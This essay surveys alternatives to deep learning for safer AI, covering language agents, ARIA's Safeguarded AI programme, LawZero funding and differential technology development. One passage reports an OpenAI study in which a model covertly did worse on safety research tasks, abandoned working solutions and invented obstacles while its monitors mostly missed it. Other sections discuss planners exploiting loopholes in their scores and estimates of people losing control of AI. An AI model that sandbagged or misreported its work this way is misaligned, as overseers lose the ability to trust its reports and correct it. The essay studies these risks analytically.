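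Better planning makes a planner more likely to exploit flaws in its score. Suppose one plan in 10,000 uses a loophole to score higher than any plan that doesn't. A planner that compares 100 random plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a plan that uses the loophole. If it compares a million, it will find about 100 of them and choose one. More computing power therefore makes the planner better at its job only if the score measures what people want.

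An engineer can at least read the goal before starting the planner, and read the plan before anyone carries it out. That would be enough for a plan involving Lego bricks. For a plan with 100,000 steps, the engineer would need software to look for harmful ones, and would have to tell the software what counts as harm. Guaranteed Safe AI has the same difficulty with its specifications, and an error in the world model would cause the same trouble in both approaches.

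Inverse planning partly addresses this problem, because a system that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to choose actions that suit several possible goals. But the system can consider only the goals that somebody has listed.

### What language models learn from people

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language models largely avoid these problems. They use "language agent" for a program that keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences and repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step. A user can tell such an agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and the language model won't interpret that as turning a brick over.

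Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were language agents. Each resident had a short biography and a diary of observations, and used a language model to plan the day. One resident, Sam Moore, decided to run in a local election and spent the day seeking support. By evening the town was discussing his chances. Anyone could read in his diary what he was trying to do.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss agents that learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. In one experiment, a program learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Researchers could tell a language agent that keys are only useful for opening chests.

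They then estimated how much language agents reduce the risk that people permanently lose control of advanced AI. They started from figures by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, all of which assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence:

| Step towards catastrophe, given the steps above it | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
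| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| People permanently lose control | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The final figures depend on how much Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose to reduce the probability of each step. They argue that language agents make the first and third steps much less likely, but they don't establish whether that means a tenth as likely or half as likely. Both reductions also depend on the same assumption, that the agent's written goals and plans control its behaviour. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is false, and the risk in that case returns to 10 per cent, the overall risk is about 2 per cent, or 40 times the lowest estimate.

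Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that language agents would become common. They recommended these agents as an alternative to agents trained by reward, but companies have since combined the two by training language models with rewards for completing long tasks, which brings back the problem of imperfect scores. The two philosophers also thought a language model would have trouble promoting goals of its own because it would not know that its answers controlled an agent. Companies now train models as agents, so the models have plenty of opportunity to learn this.

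Recent misbehaviour shows that a model can understand an instruction without following it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, but only about 10 per cent when OpenAI called it safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

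The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. These doubts had some basis, since some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many cases. A planner with no knowledge of human values would have had no such doubts and would have followed its instructions, but it would also have been unable to recognize why the task might be wrong. Absorbing human values can therefore make a system better at understanding what people want but also less obedient.

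People who worry about AI disagree about which of these effects matters more. Bengio and colleagues see imitating people as a source of danger, while Byrnes sees it as a source of safety. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he accepts that Claude's generally nice behaviour is some evidence in favour of current language models. But he expects a different kind of AI to replace them, and thinks it would not be even slightly nice without a conceptual breakthrough, because it would learn mostly by finding out what achieves its goals rather than by copying people.

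Most of the alternatives could use a language model's knowledge of human values, as CLIPS does when it estimates what a person would say. Their safety would then depend partly on that language model. A system that learned without one would avoid this dependence, but its developers would have to find another way to teach it about kindness, consent and embarrassment.

### Learning that needs little computing power

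Supporters of neurosymbolic and probabilistic AI often point out that their methods learn from fewer examples and use less energy, as the hybrid robot that played Towers of Hanoi did. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) why great efficiency could be dangerous.

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI that learns in roughly the way the human brain does. The brain shows that such a learning method exists, and he thinks it must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. People have taken up farming, science and spaceflight with the same basic brain design, without modification. He guesses that a system with human ability could be trained from scratch on about one gaming GPU, using a thousandth of the computing that language models needed in 2022.

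Rules based on computing power would have little effect on such a system. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations a second would carry out about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, less than a three-thousandth of that threshold. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such an AI. Governments cannot track every gaming computer the way they can track a few giant data centres.

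He also expects very little warning. He thinks it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive version to one far more capable than people. He thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate the early research, because it would involve small models and public papers. He says researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work as improving "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes most of them are sincere, but that they are doing the most dangerous kind of AI research.

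The estimate of one GPU is the weakest part of the case. It rests on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, a question neuroscientists have not settled. Researchers would probably build weaker versions first, which would give other people some warning, and a group with a million GPUs could still do far more with the method than a group with one. Byrnes also assumes that language models won't get there first. He thought, for example, that they would never be able to found and run a large company alone, but they have advanced quickly since then. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved math problem, as an example of something that might have resisted even billions of dollars of effort, but a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026.

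Deep learning is also becoming more efficient, so limits on computing power may become less effective whichever method wins. But Gundlach and colleagues estimated that most of the gains in language models' efficiency came from changes that help much more at large scale. If so, deep learning's need for computing power has accidentally helped governments by keeping the most capable systems in the hands of a few companies they can identify. A method that learned as well with a thousandth of the computing power would remove that advantage, even if people could read every line of it.

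None of the existing alternatives comes close to what Byrnes describes. Probabilistic programs often need more computing power than neural networks as problems grow, which would slow both their development and their misuse. They would have had to overcome this limit to pose the danger, and also to compete with language models.

### The approaches side by side

The ratings below use the five properties of a safer system that the insulin pump illustrated. "Small" means the size of the alternatives people have built so far, and "frontier" means as capable as the leading language models of December 2026. "Partly" means a property holds for some parts of the system or some of its tasks. "Probably" marks a judgement about a system nobody has built.

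How well people can specify a task depends almost entirely on the task, so every method gets the same ratings for it. "Never let the tank overflow" is easy to specify, and so are some frontier tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, but "be a good assistant" isn't. Limits on a system's actions also work much the same for every method, and they get harder to enforce as the system becomes more capable.

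The other three properties favour the alternatives at small scale. A small probabilistic program can be easier to read than a small neural network and can give accurate probabilities if its assumptions are right. Engineers can prove that a shield or a short set of rules meets its specification. It is unknown whether most of these advantages would hold at frontier scale, because they came from people writing the model, and a frontier system would have to learn most of its model.

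| Approach | People can read it | People can specify its task | People can prove it complies | People can trust its stated uncertainty | People can limit its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Small set of hand-written rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small probabilistic program | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if its assumptions are right | Yes |
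| Small neurosymbolic system | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Small network with a verifier or shield | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the world model is right | Partly | Yes |
| Frontier language model | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Frontier hand-written rules | Probably partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Probably partly |
| Frontier probabilistic program | Probably partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Probably partly |
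| Frontier neurosymbolic system | Probably partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Probably partly |
| Frontier network with a full verifier | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Probably partly |

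## Can research funding still redirect the field?

Nobody will find out how safe a frontier-scale alternative to deep learning would be unless someone pays to build one. The companies that could afford it already make money from deep learning, so attempts have mostly depended on governments and charities. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) documented its attempt in unusual detail. In 2024 it launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, and by the end of 2025 it had cancelled the part meant to develop new machine learning.

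### ARIA's original plan

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He planned to try that paper's ideas on a real system, such as an electricity grid, and set out the details in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). Frontier models would help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. Other copies of the frontier models would train a controller and search for a proof that the controller met the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" and wanted to demonstrate it in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

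He divided the work into three parts, each aimed at something sceptics say:

| What sceptics say | What ARIA would fund in reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | Tools that let experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications |
| An AI that provably meets a specification could not compete | Machine learning, to train a certified controller that works better than uncertified ones |
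| Nobody would use it | Applications, ending with an organisation running such a system for real |

Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would change how governments behave. They might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if they believed that AI with guarantees was achievable within 15 years and would earn at least 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime.

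Some invented payoffs for two countries show why those two figures matter. Racing ahead with unrestricted AI risks a disaster that hurts both countries, so even a country that races alone gets only a moderate payoff:

| | The other country waits | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country waits | 60 | 10 |
| Your country races | 40 | 20 |

If each country expects the other to wait, both do better by waiting, so an agreement can hold. But if safe AI takes so long, or earns so little along the way, that the value of waiting falls from 60 to 30, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and the agreement collapses. ARIA's demonstration was supposed to persuade governments that they were in the first situation.

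### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning part of its programme to one non-profit organisation. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to write plans over three and a half months, and then a single grant of £18 million. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody. Applicants needed strict security and governance, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for harmful specifications.

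In November 2025 it announced that it would not. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and told colleagues he would more likely than not reject every team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, and quickly agreed.

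ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make powerful AI with dangerous uses openly available, and this turned out to be false. A gatekeeper protects people only if attackers can't easily go around it. A certified grid controller, for example, doesn't stop someone from using an equally powerful chatbot to attack the grid.

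Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. The new plan came out in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had gone to the tools because AI had advanced faster than expected. She also thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society harder to attack instead.

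The tools are now meant for large groups of AI agents, whereas most proof software suits a person working through one file at a time. ARIA wants a database where many agents can try different proofs in parallel. The database would accept a theorem only after a checker had approved its proof. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, where a mistake would undermine everything else.

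ARIA's first application area is cybersecurity. By November 2026 it was spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, according to ARIA's funding page, and a separate group tries to break into each system they verify. An article about the scheme, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, asks whether the method is ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs, in which organisations worldwide corrected software that could not handle dates after 1999.

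DARPA's HACMS programme is a precedent on a smaller scale. It put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the software withstood hired attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS and DARPA's probabilistic programming programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

### Was it a failure?

Stopping made financial sense. ARIA had committed at most £1 million to planning and kept the £18 million. The winning team would have spent 2026 and 2027 adapting frontier models that companies were replacing every few months. ARIA avoided paying for a programme after the reasons for it had gone, as governments often do.

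But the original strategy did fail in one respect, because it depended on governments agreeing to restrict how people use the most powerful AI, and Ammann no longer expects that to happen in time. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem.

The sceptics' claim that certified AI could not compete is also still untested, because the work meant to test it was cancelled. Dalrymple was probably right that companies would produce models good at writing proofs, because the same skill helps with mathematics and programming. It is less clear that companies will learn to train controllers that are easy to verify. Few customers ask for such controllers, which was a reason for a public agency to fund the work.

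The change also moved the programme from the hardest part of the problem to the easiest. A verified firewall needs a model of a programming language and a computer network, while a verified grid also needs a model of weather, equipment and people. ARIA is now more likely to produce something useful by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes, but less likely to show whether guarantees can extend to the physical world. ARIA has kept the larger aim, though. Its *Funded projects* lists active theoretical work on certifying AI agents that act in the world, and Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices.

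An effort that began partly as a different way of building AI has therefore come to use deep learning. One of the open questions Ammann lists is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### LawZero's budget

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is instead asking for much more money. It started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised a little over US$35 million by the time The Logic published *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Early in 2026 it employed about 30 people, and Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that it wanted more than 200.

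In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million. LawZero announced "up to" that amount, so it may receive less. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing in Canada through two data-centre companies. Three weeks later, Bengio (2026) wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more but lacked time and people.

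The sums in industry are far larger. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. That is about $53 million an hour, so Nvidia takes in as much as LawZero's whole grant every four hours, and as much as ARIA's whole programme in about an hour and a half.

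Much of that equipment serves customers rather than research, so a more useful measure is what LawZero's money can buy. If an employee costs US$300,000 a year, 200 of them cost US$60 million, and the grant would last three and a half years with nothing left for computing. If LawZero had to match the $1.94 million that put a researcher in the top 1 per cent or so of industry pay in the study by Akcigit and colleagues, the grant would buy only about 110 years of one researcher's work. Bengio's appeal to people's consciences is partly a way to recruit them without matching industry pay.

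The grant is probably enough for LawZero to build and test a monitor for other companies' agents, but it is unlikely to cover training Scientist AI from scratch and then keeping up as the leading models improve.

### Private laboratories

Some private companies also say they are looking for something better than today's language models. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026. It wants to build models that predict how abstract features of the world will change, instead of predicting pixels or words. Harmonic, which trains models to write mathematical proofs that Lean can check, raised $100 million in July 2025. Symbolica raised about $31 million in 2024 to design models using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate. It later released software for building agents on other companies' language models.

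All three companies use neural networks. LeCun is a well-known critic of language models, but he objects to what they learn to predict and doesn't want to return to hand-written rules. If AMI Labs succeeds, it will have built another kind of deep learning system, with its knowledge still spread across its weights. Three companies are not a representative sample, but the largest sum went to a founder of deep learning. Investors seem much more willing to fund alternatives to language models than alternatives to deep learning.

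### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Public funders could try to draw researchers towards neglected methods by offering grants for work on them. The best evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own projects, but sometimes offers money for a topic it has chosen. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, compared these announcements with scientists' earlier work to see who applied. He found that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money.

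Suppose a researcher has a 20 per cent chance of winning a $2 million grant on her usual topic, so that applying is worth $400,000 on average. On an unfamiliar topic her chance is 10 per cent, because she has less experience. The new grant would have to be worth $4 million to match the old one, even before she counts the time she would spend learning the subject. These figures are invented, but they show why a funder can't expect the same sum to buy as much work on a neglected topic. Myers also found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

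Redirecting researchers is harder in AI than in medicine in some ways and easier in others. The NIH's applicants are mostly academics who depend on grants, whereas a good AI researcher can leave for a company that pays several times as much. Moving from neural networks to probabilistic programming may also be a bigger change than the ones Myers studied. On the other hand, a computer scientist doesn't need a new laboratory to change topic, and language models now make it much quicker to learn an unfamiliar programming language. Students haven't yet specialised, so a funder would probably get more for its money by paying for doctorates than by trying to persuade professors to switch.

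### CIFAR's small programme

Neural networks were once unpopular, and they are the best example of how little it can cost to support an unpopular method. The programme that CIFAR started in 2004, with Hinton as director, probably had a budget well under $1 million a year. Its members had salaries and grants from elsewhere. CIFAR mainly paid for them to meet, exchange ideas and teach students at summer schools.

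CIFAR's funding mattered more than it might seem. In 2006 members of the group published ways to train deeper networks one layer at a time, including the deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues later moved to graphics chips. In 2007 the organisers of the leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS rejected a proposed workshop on deep learning, so the group used CIFAR's money to hold its own nearby. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition five years later, in 2012.

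Funders can't count on repeating CIFAR's success by finding the next Hinton and giving him a few hundred thousand dollars a year. People remember CIFAR's programme because it succeeded, and most small programmes for unpopular methods are forgotten. If only one in 20 works, running 20 of them for ten years at $500,000 a year each would cost $100 million. That is still cheap for a method as important as deep learning, but the funder would have to accept 19 failures without knowing in advance which programmes would fail.

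The comparison with today is weakest at the final step, the demonstration that wins over the field. In 2012, two graphics cards were enough to beat every other entrant in a competition people cared about. A small group with a new method would now have to compete with models that cost vastly more to train. Cheap programmes can still keep a method and its experts going until conditions change, as CIFAR's did, but they can't pay for that demonstration.

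### How submarines shaped nuclear power

Nuclear power is a warning about how hard it is to change course later. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, cooled by ordinary water. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that this design won largely because the US Navy chose it for submarines in the 1950s, not because it was the best for generating electricity.

The Navy needed a compact reactor quickly and paid to develop one. When the American government wanted a civilian power station, the Navy's light-water design was the most advanced, and Westinghouse adapted it for the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. In the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric sold complete power stations at fixed prices and lost money on them, but each one gave their engineers more experience. By the time rival designs were ready to sell, light water had a long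 lead. France had developed its own gas-cooled reactors but gave them up for light water around 1970.

The history of light water reactors is a real engineering example of Arthur's model of competing technologies. It resembles the history of AI in that a buyer with different needs paid for the early development. The Navy funded light water reactors in roughly the way that video gamers funded the graphics chips later used for neural networks.

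Cowan's case is stronger than the case against deep learning because the rival reactors existed. Canada built heavy-water reactors that supplied electricity for decades, and Britain ran gas-cooled ones, so engineers could compare the designs at full size. No known probabilistic program does what a language model does.

AI should also be easier to change than nuclear power in some ways. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, whereas a company can replace its AI model overnight. If a better method appeared, customers would have little reason to delay switching. But the chips, software and skills behind the models are hard to replace, so a new method that could use most of them would spread much faster than one that needed its own.

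### Four ways to spend the money

Funders who want safer AI have about four options. The costs and times below are rough estimates, and the costs are for a serious attempt that may fail.

| Strategy | Cost | Time before it matters | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace deep learning with another method | Billions of dollars | Ten years or more | The new method never catches up, or loses its safety advantages as it grows |
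| Add safe components to deep learning | Tens to hundreds of millions | One to five years | The components cover only what people can specify |
| Change what benchmarks and buyers reward | Millions for tests, far more for purchases | Two to ten years | Developers satisfy the test without becoming safer |
| Develop different hardware | $30–80 million for a chip, plus software | Three to ten years | Ordinary chips overtake it, or it isn't any safer |

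**Replacing deep learning** is the only option that would fully redirect the field, and it is the least likely to succeed. CIFAR's group took eight years to get from its first meetings to AlexNet, and its members had already worked on neural networks for decades. A laboratory with $1 billion that competes with companies spending $100 billion must match their results with a hundredth of the money, while those results keep improving. ARIA's original plan was less ambitious, since it would still have used frontier models, but advances in those models overtook it in less than two years.

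**Adding components** to neural networks avoids competing with them, because a shield, a monitor or a proof checker can become more useful as the network improves. ARIA's cybersecurity projects cost an average of £2.75 million each, and a team can find out within a few months whether its approach works. LawZero's first product, a monitor for other companies' agents, is another example. The danger is that people will work only on the parts that are easy to verify. A company could run its AI agents on a perfectly secure computer and still not know whether they were giving honest advice.

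**Changing the rewards** has worked before. DARPA's speech contests turned their field towards statistical methods in about three years, on a small budget. But a contest works best when somebody wants to buy the winning entry. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if manufacturers met a set standard. A government could similarly promise to buy the first email server with a proof that strangers can't read the messages, and it would pay nothing if nobody succeeded.

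The standard would need careful wording, because a supplier could easily prove that a server never shows messages to strangers if it never delivers any messages. A buyer would have to specify what the server must do as well as what it mustn't, and pay somebody independent to attack it, as ARIA does.

**Different hardware** has the least direct connection to safety. A chip that made random sampling much more efficient could help probabilistic programs. But GenJAX got a large improvement on ordinary graphics chips through better software, which costs less than new hardware and doesn't become obsolete when Nvidia releases a new chip. Deep learning companies would probably use a sampling chip too, since some neural networks generate images by sampling.

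On this evidence, grants of the size that ARIA and LawZero have received can change the systems built around the leading models, and perhaps what customers demand of the models, but are very unlikely to replace deep learning as the method used to build them. The main exception would be a discovery that made another method far more efficient, and funders can make such a discovery more likely only by supporting many small groups for a long time.

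### Speeding up the right things

Such a discovery might not make people safer. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposed that governments and funders should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, bringing forward those that reduce risks relative to those that create them. The paper distinguished technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend people against it, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk. Solar power is a substitute for coal, for example, and a vaccine is a defence against an engineered virus.

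Better ways to interpret neural networks would make them safer. Verified software would defend against AI-assisted hackers. A probabilistic system would be a substitute for a language model if it could do the same job.

Suppose that a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 2030 and a safeguard against it in 2032, and that every year without the safeguard carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster. A funder is considering two projects, both of which would bring the safeguard forward:

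| | Capability arrives | Safeguard arrives | Years without protection | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 2030 | 2032 | 2 | About 4% |
| Proof tools | 2029 | 2029 | 0 | None from this source |
| New learning method | 2027 | 2031 | 4 | About 8% |

Both projects help with safety in that the safeguard arrives sooner. But the new learning method brings the danger forward by three years and the safeguard by only one, so it doubles the risk. In practice, nobody knows these dates, and people who invent a method tend to be optimistic about its effect on safety.

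This leads to the objection that funding an alternative reduces risk only if the alternative replaces the dangerous technology, and companies could easily combine the two. Suppose a non-profit invents a readable method that matches the leading models with a hundredth of the computing power. The companies would copy it and run it on all of their chips, which could produce something far more capable than anything that exists now. They would keep the parts that made it readable only if those parts didn't slow it down. Byrnes's worry about very efficient learning methods applies here too.

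This objection doesn't apply equally to all research on alternatives. A tool that checks an AI's work adds less to the AI's capabilities than a new learning method does. The objection also doesn't apply to an alternative that fails to become powerful, but that alternative wouldn't replace deep learning.

In 2024, Dalrymple wrote that success in the machine-learning part would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. ARIA therefore planned to publish the tools openly and keep the machine learning in a secure organisation, which would decide what to release. That organisation was never created, and the tools are still due to be open to everyone.

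Dalrymple now hopes that frontier companies will use the tools to train their next models, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. He calls this a "win-win", because the models would get better at proving software secure and the tools would become more valuable. It may well be one, as long as defenders use the models to repair important software before attackers use them to find its weaknesses. But a model that trains on millions of hard proofs will probably also get better at other kinds of reasoning, and ARIA can't control how companies use that ability.
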